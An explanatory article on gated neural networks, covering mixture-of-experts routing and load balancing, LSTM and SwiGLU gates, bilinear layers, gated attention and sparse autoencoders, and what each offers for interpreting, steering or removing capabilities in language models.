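# Gated Networks and Mixture-of-Experts Models: Interpretability and Control for Safety

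## What is a gate, and how does a mixture-of-experts model choose what to compute?

In a neural network, a gate is a learned multiplier whose value depends on the input. It scales a signal computed from the same input, so that the signal passes almost unchanged for some inputs and almost vanishes for others. Some gates also control whether a part of the network runs at all. The best-known design with such gates is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

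Engineers chose this design because it saves computation. AI safety researchers are interested in it because an MoE model is divided into blocks, and anyone who runs it can log which blocks ran for which token. A dense model, which uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every token, has no such obvious divisions. If different blocks did recognisably different jobs, researchers could interpret that log, overrule the router, or delete a block that held dangerous knowledge. The architecture alone does not guarantee that the blocks divide the work this way, because the router learns its choices from a training objective designed for other purposes.

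### Soft gates and hard routing

The simplest gate has the form

output = g(x) · v(x)

where x is the input, v(x) is the signal and g(x) is the gate. A common choice for g is the logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any score z into a number between 0 and 1. Take a signal of 4.0. With a gate score of 2 the sigmoid gives 0.88, and 3.52 gets through. With a score of −3 it gives 0.047, and only 0.19 gets through. This is a soft gate. It never closes completely, so the network has to compute v(x) every time, even when it then discards nearly all of it. The gated units inside ordinary layers, such as the LSTM cell and the SwiGLU layer, use multipliers of this general sort.

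Hard routing sets the gate to exactly zero for most parts of the network, rather than scaling every part smoothly. Parts with a zero gate need not run, which saves computation. MoE layers combine both mechanisms by first making a hard choice of experts, then applying soft weights to the outputs of the chosen ones.

### From competing experts to sparse layers

When one network learns several subtasks, the weight changes for one subtask disturb what the network has learned for another. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addresses this problem by dividing the work among several small expert networks. A gating network assigns training cases to experts, so an error mainly changes the experts responsible for it.

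Earlier versions had blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend. Every expert then had to learn to cancel whatever error the others left, and many experts ended up working on each case. Jacobs and colleagues let the gating network pick a single expert at random, expert i with probability pᵢ, and took the expected error

E = Σ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

where d is the desired output and oᵢ the output of expert i. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer alone, and an expert that does better than the weighted average gains responsibility for that case. (In their simulations they used a logarithmic variant, which lets the best-fitting expert adapt fastest early in training.)

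They tested the method on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, using experts so simple that each could draw only one straight line between classes. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size (1,124 against 2,209 in the smaller comparison) and reached the same test accuracy of 90%. In one run, an expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels while two others handled the second pair. This division of labour was easy to see by plotting the experts' lines, because each recording had only two input numbers. Whether a mixture started with four experts or eight, all but two or three finished with a gate of practically zero, an effect that later designers worked hard to prevent.

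In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (a 1993 memo, with a journal version in 1994), Jordan and Jacobs arranged gating networks in a tree and computed their outputs with the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. They wanted soft borders between the experts' regions of the input space because a hard split leaves each expert with only its own share of the data, which makes its estimates noisier. With a soft split, data near a border inform the experts on both sides. Large parameters in the gating networks make the split sharp, close to a switch, while parameters of zero give a fixed average of all experts.

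Blending of this kind needs the output of every expert, so a bigger mixture takes more computation to run. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) placed an MoE layer between two layers of a recurrent language model. They kept only the highest few gate values and set the rest to zero, so only the selected experts had to run. With four experts active per token and computation roughly constant, they raised the number of experts from 4 to 4,096, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, lower being better) fell by 24%. Their largest models had 137 billion parameters. By 2020 MoE layers were being used in transformers, the architecture of present language models, notably in a system called GShard. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the routing in such models, cut the number of active experts to one and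 trained models of up to a trillion parameters.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls MoE architectures the "dominant choice" for scaling large language models. The paper asserts this without counting models, but recent open-weight releases (models whose parameters anyone can download) are consistent with it. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses MoE models from the Intern-S2, Qwen3.5 and Google Gemma 4 families in its experiments.

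### One layer, step by step

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes updates and adds them back:

new r = r + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward part processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward part with a router and a set of experts. Each expert is a small feed-forward network with its own parameters.

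The layer begins by scoring the experts. The router holds one learned vector wᵢ for each of the N experts, and the score, or logit, of expert i is the dot product

hᵢ = wᵢ · x

where x is the token's current vector after normalisation. The score is high when x points in the direction of wᵢ. A single matrix multiplication yields all N scores, before any expert has run, so the choice cannot depend on what the experts would have produced.

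Top-k routing then keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set S. The other N − k experts do nothing for this token. A softmax over the survivors turns their scores into weights,

gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ), summing over the j in S

and the layer adds the weighted sum of the experts' outputs Eᵢ(x) to the residual stream:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summing over the i in S

new r = r + y

Take a layer with four experts, k = 2, and a token for which the logits are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest logits, so the layer runs only those two. The exponentials of their logits are 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11, so the weights are 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72 / 10.11 = 0.27. For simplicity, suppose vectors have two entries, expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2). The layer then adds 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54) to the stream.

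Expert 2 has little more than a third of expert 1's weight here but contributes nearly three quarters as much, because its output vector is longer. Router weights alone therefore don't measure an expert's importance. Herbst and colleagues warn of the same problem in real models, where a selected expert's output may still be close to zero.

The weights also depend on a convention. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) describes two common variants. One takes the softmax over all experts before selection, which in the example gives 0.64 and 0.23. These sum to 0.87, so the layer's output shrinks whenever the router spreads its probability widely. The other rescales the selected weights to sum to one, as above. DeepSeek-V3, a late-2024 model whose routing many later designs copy, passes each logit through a separate sigmoid instead of using a softmax, as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts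 Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains. The logits 2.0 and 1.0 become 0.88 and 0.73, which rescale to weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The same logits can therefore produce nearly equal weights in one model and very unequal weights in another.

A small change in x can change which experts the router selects. If the third logit in the example rose from 0.1 to 1.1, expert 3 would displace expert 2. Expert 2's weight would drop from 0.27 to zero and expert 3's would jump from zero to 0.29, even though expert 3's score would be only slightly higher than expert 2's. Shazeer and colleagues acknowledged that their gating function has "theoretically scary discontinuities" but reported that these caused no practical trouble in training. The jumps deserve more attention from anyone who wants to predict or control a model's behaviour, because two nearly identical inputs can pass through different parameters.

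All this happens separately for every token in every MoE layer. Two tokens in the same sentence can go to different experts, and so can the same word in different contexts. The model that ElKady and colleagues fine-tuned has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts in total. Experts are numbered separately within each layer, so expert 17 in one layer has no built-in relation to expert 17 in the next.

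Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model by backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Selecting an expert has no useful derivative, because an expert is either selected or not. The router therefore learns through the weights gᵢ of the experts it selected. If expert 1's output helped to predict the next token, training raises g₁ for similar tokens. With k = 1, the rescaled weight would always equal one and give the router no signal, so Fedus and colleagues multiply the chosen expert's output by its probability from the full softmax.

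### Shared experts and routing sparsity

Current models have far more than four experts per layer. DeepSeek-V3 runs 8 of 256 routed experts for each token, plus one expert that always runs, according to *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026). *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 has 128 experts and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 has 384.

A shared expert bypasses the router and runs for every token, and its output is added to the weighted sum. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every token needs some common knowledge, and without a shared expert each routed expert would have to store its own copy. Storing that knowledge in the shared expert should leave the routed experts free to specialize. Qwen3-235B-A22B, however, has no shared expert, so its routed experts have to learn any common skills the model needs.

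The same survey explains why models now use many small experts. A layer that runs two of its 16 experts for each token has 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four and the layer runs eight of the resulting 64, it does about the same amount of work per token, but the router can choose among 4.4 billion combinations. This lets the model assemble its computation from smaller pieces, though a single piece may correspond less closely to anything a person would recognise as a skill.

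Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the total number of experts in a layer, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. It is 8 / 256, or about 0.03, for DeepSeek-V3's routed experts, about 0.06 for Qwen3 (eight of 128), and 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with larger experts (two of eight). The ratio differs from the share of parameters in use, because attention and the other common parts run on every token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has a routing sparsity of 6% but uses 22 of its 235 billion parameters at a time, or 9%. Interventions on the router are therefore limited, because knowledge stored in attention, in the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) or in a shared expert remains available whichever routed experts the router selects.

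*DeepSeek-V4* describes hash routing in the model's first few MoE layers, where a fixed formula assigns experts based on the input token's identity. A given token goes to the same experts in these layers regardless of context, so there is no learned choice of experts to interpret.

### Why routers collapse, and how training prevents it

Without a mechanism to balance the load, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed this and described the feedback loop behind it. At the start, some experts are slightly better than others by chance. The router sends them more tokens, so they train faster and improve, and the router then sends them even more. The neglected experts cannot catch up, because an expert that does not run on a token receives no training signal from it, and neither does the expert's row in the router. Experts in the 1991 vowel simulations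 became idle in a similar way, but this was not a problem there. In a language model, idle experts waste memory. When experts sit on different chips, an overloaded expert also slows the whole layer, which has to wait for the busiest one to finish.

In the Switch Transformer, uneven routing can leave some tokens without an expert. Each expert can process only a fixed number of tokens per batch, equal to an even share multiplied by a safety margin. With 800 tokens, four experts and a margin of 1.25, each expert can process up to 250. If the router sends all 800 to one expert, no expert processes the other 550, and they pass through the residual stream unchanged.

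The standard remedy is load balancing, an extra term in the training loss. In the form that Fedus and colleagues gave it, the term is

L = α · N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ, summing over all N experts

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to expert i over the same batch, and α sets the strength of the pressure. They used α = 0.01.

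With four experts in even use, every fᵢ and every Pᵢ is 0.25. The sum is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and multiplying by N = 4 gives 1, so L = α = 0.01. If the router instead sends every token to expert 1 with probability 1, then f₁ = P₁ = 1, the sum is 1, and L = 4α = 0.04. If every token still goes to expert 1 but the router gives it a probability of 0.4, L is only 1.6α. The fractions fᵢ come from counting and have no derivative, so training can act only on the probabilities Pᵢ. It pushes each one down in proportion to the fraction of tokens that the expert receives.

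Experts can specialise even under a balancing loss, because the loss depends only on average use across a set of tokens. Suppose a batch is one quarter French, one quarter Python code, one quarter law and one quarter recipes, and the router sends each quarter to its own expert with certainty. Every fᵢ and Pᵢ is still 0.25, and L is still α. If a developer instead computes the loss within each document, a Python file that goes entirely to one expert incurs the full penalty of 4α. Qwen3 balances over the global batch, while DeepSeek-V4 adds a slight penalty within each sequence to prevent extreme cases, so the two model families restrict specialisation rather differently.

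Even the batch-wide penalty produces gradients unrelated to predicting text, and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that these can conflict with specialisation and harm the main task. A weak penalty permits collapse, but a strong one sends tokens to less suitable experts.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, took the pressure out of the loss altogether. Their method gives each expert a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router selects the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the ordinary score, but computes the weights from sᵢ alone. After each training batch the method counts the tokens per expert and nudges every bias by a fixed small step u:

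bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

The bias makes busy experts a little harder to select and idle ones a little easier. In the four-expert example, the sigmoid scores are 0.88, 0.73, 0.52 and 0.27. If expert 2 has been too busy and has a bias of −0.15, while expert 3 has been idle and has a bias of +0.10, their scores for selection are 0.58 and 0.62. Expert 3 therefore takes second place. The weights are calculated from the unbiased scores of 0.88 and 0.52, which gives 0.63 for expert 1 and 0.37 for expert 3. With a step of 0.001, which worked best in the paper's experiments, a bias of −0.15 takes at least 150 batches to build up.

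They compared the two methods on models of one and three billion parameters. They measured imbalance as the busiest expert's excess load relative to a fair share. It fell from 0.72 to 0.04 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the larger. Perplexity improved only slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger.

Expert Choice balances the load perfectly by having each expert choose a fixed quota of tokens, but Wang and colleagues show that it leaks information. A later token can push an earlier one out of an expert's quota, so the routing of earlier tokens can reveal something about the later text that the model has to predict. The researchers calculate that a nine-layer model with two of 16 experts active per token could leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next one. The bias method avoids this problem because it uses only data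 from past batches.

Large models have since adopted bias-based balancing. *DeepSeek-V4* combines it with the sequence-level penalty mentioned above. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 instead uses Quantile Balancing, which sets the allocation from the distribution of router scores and has no strength α to tune. The bias makes expert selection harder to interpret. In the example just given, expert 2 had the higher score, but expert 3 processed the token because expert 2 had been busy in earlier batches. A log of selected experts therefore reflects both the token's content and the experts' load during training, and only the unbiased scores can separate the two.

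### What the training objective leaves out

*EMO* (2026) writes the training objective of an ordinary MoE model as the usual next-token prediction loss plus auxiliary terms such as load balancing. The prediction term rewards whatever division of labour lowers the error, and the balancing term rewards spreading tokens evenly across experts. Neither term requires an expert to do a job that a person could name. Two experts may overlap heavily, or one may handle both closing brackets and Finnish verb endings, without raising the loss, as long as the predictions are good. Interpretable experts, where they occur, are therefore a by-product of training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that what experts specialise in "remains controversial".

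There is still a serious reason to expect some benefit, but explaining it requires a few more terms. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers that flow through it). A neuron is a single activation. It is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Herbst and colleagues attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

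Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: drug dosages as the direction (1, 0), Python code as (0, 1), and Portuguese as (0.7, 0.7), which lies between them. Neuron 1 fires for both dosages and Portuguese, so it is polysemantic, and a researcher who looks at it alone cannot tell a weak hint of dosages from ordinary Portuguese. The features also interfere. A Python script that calculates drug dosages produces (1, 1), which points in the same direction as strongly Portuguese text. This causes few errors in training if such scripts are rare there. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so many directions can be almost at right angles to one another. Any two features therefore interfere much less than in this example, though many more features can share a neuron.

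Routing might relieve this pressure. If the router sent all Portuguese tokens to another expert, the two neurons would have only dosages and code to represent, and each feature could have its own neuron. By this reasoning, sparser routing should give each expert a narrower range of inputs and less need for superposition. The argument depends on the router dividing the text in a way that separates features. A router that sent half of the Portuguese, half of the code and half of the dosages to each expert would satisfy the balancing loss equally well, but each expert would still have to represent all three features.

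### Inspecting, steering and removing

Researchers can use gates to interpret or control a model in three ways, but success with one does not imply success with the others.

Inspecting a part of the model means finding out what it computes. For the token with logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, a researcher would record that experts 1 and 2 ran, collect many other tokens for which expert 1 runs, and propose a description of what expert 1 computes. The description is good if it predicts when the expert will run and what effect it will have, including for text the researcher has not yet looked at.

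Steering means changing the model's behaviour at run time without retraining. Someone who believes that expert 1 drives an unwanted behaviour can set its logit to minus infinity. Experts 2 and 3 then run in its place, with weights of 0.71 and 0.29. Steering succeeds if the behaviour changes as intended and the model keeps its other abilities. An accurate description of expert 1 does not guarantee success, because the replacement experts or the shared parts of the layer may produce the same behaviour. Anyone who controls the software that runs the model can also easily undo the intervention.

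Removing a capability means that the model no longer has it. In this example, the developer deletes expert 1's parameters and its row in the router before release. On the example token, this gives the same result as steering, including the weights of 0.71 and 0.29, but no change of settings can restore the deleted parameters. Jin and colleagues argue that open-weight models need something of this kind because users can remove outside safeguards, such as filters, once the weights are public. Deletion works only to the extent that the knowledge was confined to the deleted expert. If some of it is also in attention or the remaining experts, further training can revive it. A low test score at release is therefore weak evidence that the capability is gone, and testing the model after further fine-tuning is a harder test.

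## What can be read from the gates inside a single layer?

The soft gates inside ordinary layers are useful for safety mainly as something to inspect, because they do not mark out a block that a developer could delete. The layer's design heavily affects how much a person can learn from a log of gate values.

### Memory cells in the LSTM

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. Each cell holds a single number, c. At step t the network computes three gates and a candidate value for each cell, all from the current input and the network's own previous output:

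f = σ(…), i = σ(…), o = σ(…), g = tanh(…)

Each of the four has its own learned weights, and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The cell's new content and its output h are then

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g

h(t) = o · tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f sets how much of the old content the cell keeps. Despite the gate's name, a value near 1 means the cell keeps almost everything. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate g enters the cell, and the output gate o sets how much of the content reaches the rest of the network.

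Suppose a cell holds 1.0 and nothing new enters. If the forget gate f is 0.99 at every step, 0.37 of the content is left after 100 steps. If f is 0.9, less than 0.00003 is left. This modest difference in f determines whether a memory lasts hundreds of steps or a few dozen. The forget gate also affects training, because the error signal travels back through the cell undiminished until it reaches a step where f is well below 1.

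Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code, and coloured the text by the value of individual cells. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed steadily until the next line break, so it worked as a line-length counter. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the parentheses after an "if", and the value of another rose with the indentation of the code. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100 characters.

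The models' predictions are consistent with this. Lines in the novel break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted the breaks much better than a statistical model that could use only the last 20 characters. But Karpathy and colleagues matched cells to text by eye, and did not switch off the line counter to see whether the predictions got worse. They also chose which examples to show. The paper doesn't report what share of cells were readable, though Karpathy's informal estimate at the time was about 5%.

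The researchers counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept their content for very long stretches. No forget gate stayed near zero throughout. Most gates in the first layer stayed between the two thresholds, which the researchers could not explain. They could tell from these statistics how long a cell kept its content, but they had to compare the cell's value with the text to find out what the content was.

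### SwiGLU and the meaning of "the neuron fired"

Transformers have no memory cells of this kind, but their feed-forward layers now usually contain gates. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the design to the gated linear unit of 2017 and to variants that Shazeer tried in transformers in 2020. One of these variants, SwiGLU, has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. In an MoE model, each expert is typically a small SwiGLU layer.

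Shazeer had no explanation for why the gated variants worked and credited "divine benevolence". *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) proposes that they work because they approximate a curve with quadratic pieces, while an ordinary layer uses straight ones. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts a gated layer's error by a factor of eight, compared with four for an ordinary layer.

A neuron in a SwiGLU layer has two input weight vectors and one output vector. From the token's vector x it computes a gate input z and a value v, and multiplies them after passing z through a function called Swish:

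z = w_gate · x, v = w_in · x

a = Swish(z) · v, where Swish(z) = z · σ(z)

The layer adds a · w_out to the residual stream. For large positive z, Swish(z) is almost z, and for large negative z it is almost zero. Its minimum is −0.28, near z = −1.28.

A neuron with gate input 2 and value −0.5 has a negative activation even though its gate is wide open. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, so Swish(2) is 1.76 and the activation is 1.76 × −0.5 = −0.88. The neuron therefore subtracts 0.88 times its output vector. If the gate input is −1 and the value is −3, the activation is positive even though both inputs are negative. The sigmoid of −1 is 0.27, so Swish(−1) is −0.27 and the activation is −0.27 × −3 = +0.81. A gate input of 2 with a value of 0.46 produces the same activation.

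| Gate input z | Value v | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | +0.81 | adds w_out |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.88 | subtracts w_out |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | subtracts w_out |
| −1 | −3 | +0.81 | adds w_out |

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it and look for a theme. With SwiGLU, an activation of +0.81 may mean that the input aligns with both of the neuron's input vectors or that it points away from both. Saying that the neuron fired is therefore ambiguous, and a neuron may look polysemantic only because the collected texts mix different sign patterns.

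Many interpretability tools still treat negative gate inputs as inert, a habit from ReLU, an older activation function that outputs exactly zero for every negative input. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) challenges this practice in models where the negative region is not inert. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points away from the word "again". Its strong positive activations often come just before "meanwhile" or "instead", where they make "again" less likely. On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate input is weakly negative and the value is positive, so the activation is negative. The output vector is then subtracted, which makes "again" more likely. A tool that rounded the negative gate to zero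 would miss this second effect.

Their follow-up, *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), is an open-source tool that separates all four sign patterns for each neuron. For each pattern, it shows example texts and how often the pattern occurs. This addresses the mixture in the table, but a person still has to work out what each pattern's texts have in common.

The 2025 paper also compares the neurons' weight vectors without running any text. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Across 12 models, w_gate and w_in were usually close to right angles. In several case studies, both vectors still tested for the same concept, which is possible when the concept's direction lies between them. For example, if w_gate is (1, 0), w_in is (0, 1) and the concept is (1, 1), each vector has a similarity of about 0.7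 to the concept and 0 to the other vector. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. Both inputs to the neuron are positive on only a quarter of the plane, whereas a single test would cover half of it, so activating the neuron this way requires a closer match to the concept.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write in roughly the same direction as one of their input vectors, or in the opposite direction, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half do. Most of these neurons strengthen a direction that is already in the residual stream if a separate gate condition holds. In the last layers, a larger share remove the direction they respond to. These findings cover every neuron in the model, which makes them more useful than a few striking examples. The neurons' purpose is less certain, because the six detailed case studies all come from the last layers of one model and the researchers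 picked neurons they expected to be interpretable.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use a simpler division, treating each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. When the gate pre-activation z is large and positive, Swish(z) is nearly z, so the activation is nearly z · v. Each feature then has its own input direction, since large positive products come from inputs along w_in + w_gate and large negative products from inputs along w_in − w_gate.

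This split groups the first and last rows of the table together. That matters little for strong activations, because Swish never falls below −0.28. An activation of 5 would require a value of about −18 if the gate input were negative, but an open gate can produce it with a gate input and a value of about 2.35 each. A weak activation could still come from either row. In an automated sorting test on Gemma 3 4B, the texts behind a neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as those behind features that researchers had trained a separate network to find. When the test drew on the whole range of activations, the neurons did noticeably worse.

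### Bilinear layers

If the trouble comes from Swish, one remedy is to leave it out. A bilinear layer multiplies the gate input by the value directly:

a = (w_gate · x)(w_in · x)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, build on a suggestion that Sharkey made in 2023, that such layers are easier to analyse because their output contains only products of pairs of inputs. Choose any direction in the layer's output, for instance the one that raises the score of a particular word. The layer's contribution along that direction is a quadratic form,

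output = xᵀQx = Σ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

where the table of numbers Q comes entirely from the weights. Q can always be made symmetric, because xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same product. A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors at right angles to each other, and in terms of these the output becomes

output = Σ λₖ (eₖ · x)²

Each eigenvector eₖ is an input pattern, and its eigenvalue λₖ determines how strongly and in which direction a match moves the output. The patterns don't interact, so a researcher can study them one at a time and ignore those with tiny eigenvalues.

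The smallest example is a layer that multiplies two inputs, x₁ · x₂. Q has zeros on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +0.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5. For the input (3, 2), the first eigenvector contributes 0.5 × (5/√2)² = 6.25 and the second contributes −0.5 × (1/√2)² = −0.25. The total is 6, the product of 3 and 2. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the same sum and difference directions for SwiGLU neurons, which behave almost like bilinear ones when the gate is wide open.

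Bilinear layers still have the sign ambiguity. The input (−3, −2) also gives 6, because squaring discards the sign of the match. But the ambiguity becomes exact and visible in the weights, so a researcher can account for it before looking at any text.

Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. For the digit 5, two of them responded to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part of the digit. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Separate training runs produced similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

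The researchers also used the eigenvectors to find a fault. In models trained without protection against overfitting, some eigenvectors gave weight to stray pixels at the edge of the image. They designed a mask by hand that altered only edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of the images, and it made the classifier mistake other digits for the one they had chosen. This is stronger evidence than the eigenvectors' resemblance to pen strokes, because the researchers predicted a failure from the weights and then produced it.

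Language models were harder to interpret. In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, the researchers traced how "not" reverses the sentiment of the next word. The layer multiplies features for negation by features that favour negative words, and the product activates an output feature that raises the probability of words like "good". Neither kind of input feature has much effect alone. When the output feature was active, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with its activity. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example. In a wider test on three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

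In a deep model, however, researchers have to supply the output directions. Pearce and colleagues took them from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into many rarely active features. The autoencoder depends on the text used to train it, which undercuts the promise of reading a model from its weights alone. The eigenvectors also worked better when the researchers trained the autoencoder for longer. With 16 times as many training steps, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed.

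The bilinear layer appears to perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU. In models of about 30 million parameters, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU on the same amount of data. With equal training time the gap nearly vanished (1.337 against 1.336), because the bilinear layer runs faster. The researchers also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. They replaced Swish(z) with z · σ(βz) and gradually lowered β from 1 to 0, where the function becomes z/2. After 400 million tokens of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control model, or roughly 5% in perplexity. These results don't show how much the conversion would raise the loss of a model a thousand times larger, and the open models listed above still use SwiGLU.

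### Gated attention

Gates can also be applied to the attention part of a layer. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens it can attend to and outputs the weighted average of their vectors. The weights come from a softmax, so they must sum to 1 even when no token holds anything the head can use. Many models put the unneeded weight on the first token of the text, which is then called an attention sink. This weight has little to do with the first token's meaning, so it can mislead someone who uses attention weights to judge which tokens matter.

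Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, place a gate directly after the weighted average:

gated output = σ(W_g x) · attention output

Here x is the vector of the token for which the head is computing an output. If the gate is 0.02, only 2% of the average gets through, whatever the attention weights are. The head can therefore keep its contribution near zero without putting its weight on the first token.

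They trained both dense and MoE models on 3.5 trillion tokens with this gate, and neither kind developed an attention sink. They attribute this to the gate's sparse values, which are close to zero for much of the head's output. The gate also improved performance, partly because it adds a nonlinear step between two linear ones.

This removes one known distortion from the attention map, but attention weights can now mislead in a new way if they are read without the gate values. A token with an attention weight of 0.9 and a gate value of 0.02 has an effective weight of 0.018, while a token with an attention weight of 0.1 and a gate value of 0.9 has an effective weight of 0.09, five times as much.

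### Sparse autoencoders, with and without gates

The gates so far belong to the model that researchers want to understand. A gate can also be part of the instrument they use to study it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x from a model, turns it into a longer list of feature strengths, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

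Each dⱼ is a learned direction, one per feature, and fⱼ states how much of it is present. Researchers train the SAE on activations from a large body of text to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term penalises total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero for any given token. The features are learned without labels, and after training researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and propose a name for it.

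The earlier two-neuron layer, with dosages at (1, 0), code at (0, 1) and Portuguese at (0.7, 0.7), shows why the penalty matters. An SAE with these three directions can rebuild the activation (0.7, 0.7) as one unit of Portuguese, with a penalty of 1λ, or as 0.7 of dosages plus 0.7 of code, with a penalty of 1.4λ. The SAE correctly uses Portuguese, which has the lower penalty. But a Python script that calculates dosages has activation (1, 1), and the SAE again uses Portuguese because its penalty is lower (1.43λ against 2λ), even though the correct features are dosages and code. An SAE recovers the right features only to the extent that those features rarely occur together.

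The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature of unit length is present with strength 4 and λ is 1. The SAE minimises (4 − f)² + f, which gives f = 3.5 instead of 4. Every active feature comes out too weak because the penalty that switches off irrelevant features also lowers the activations of relevant ones.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the question of whether a feature is present from the question of how strong it is. Their encoder computes two numbers for each feature:

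πⱼ = gate score, mⱼ = magnitude

fⱼ = mⱼ if πⱼ > 0, otherwise 0

The sparsity penalty acts only on the gate scores, so in the example it can close the gates of irrelevant features while the relevant feature's magnitude can reach 4. Glen Taggart found in parallel that a similar method improved SAE training.

Newer dictionaries (sets of learned features like these) get much the same separation with a simpler design. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the two rules now in common use, TopK and JumpReLU. TopK keeps the k largest feature strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero, just as a router selects experts, so it needs no penalty on strength. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and passes any strength above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1, a strength of 4 stays 4 and a strength of 0.8 becomes 0.

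Researchers have also shifted from studying activations to studying the computation a layer performs. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, while a transcoder takes a feed-forward layer's input and predicts the layer's output through a sparse set of features. Researchers can then trace a computation through these features instead of the layer's neurons.

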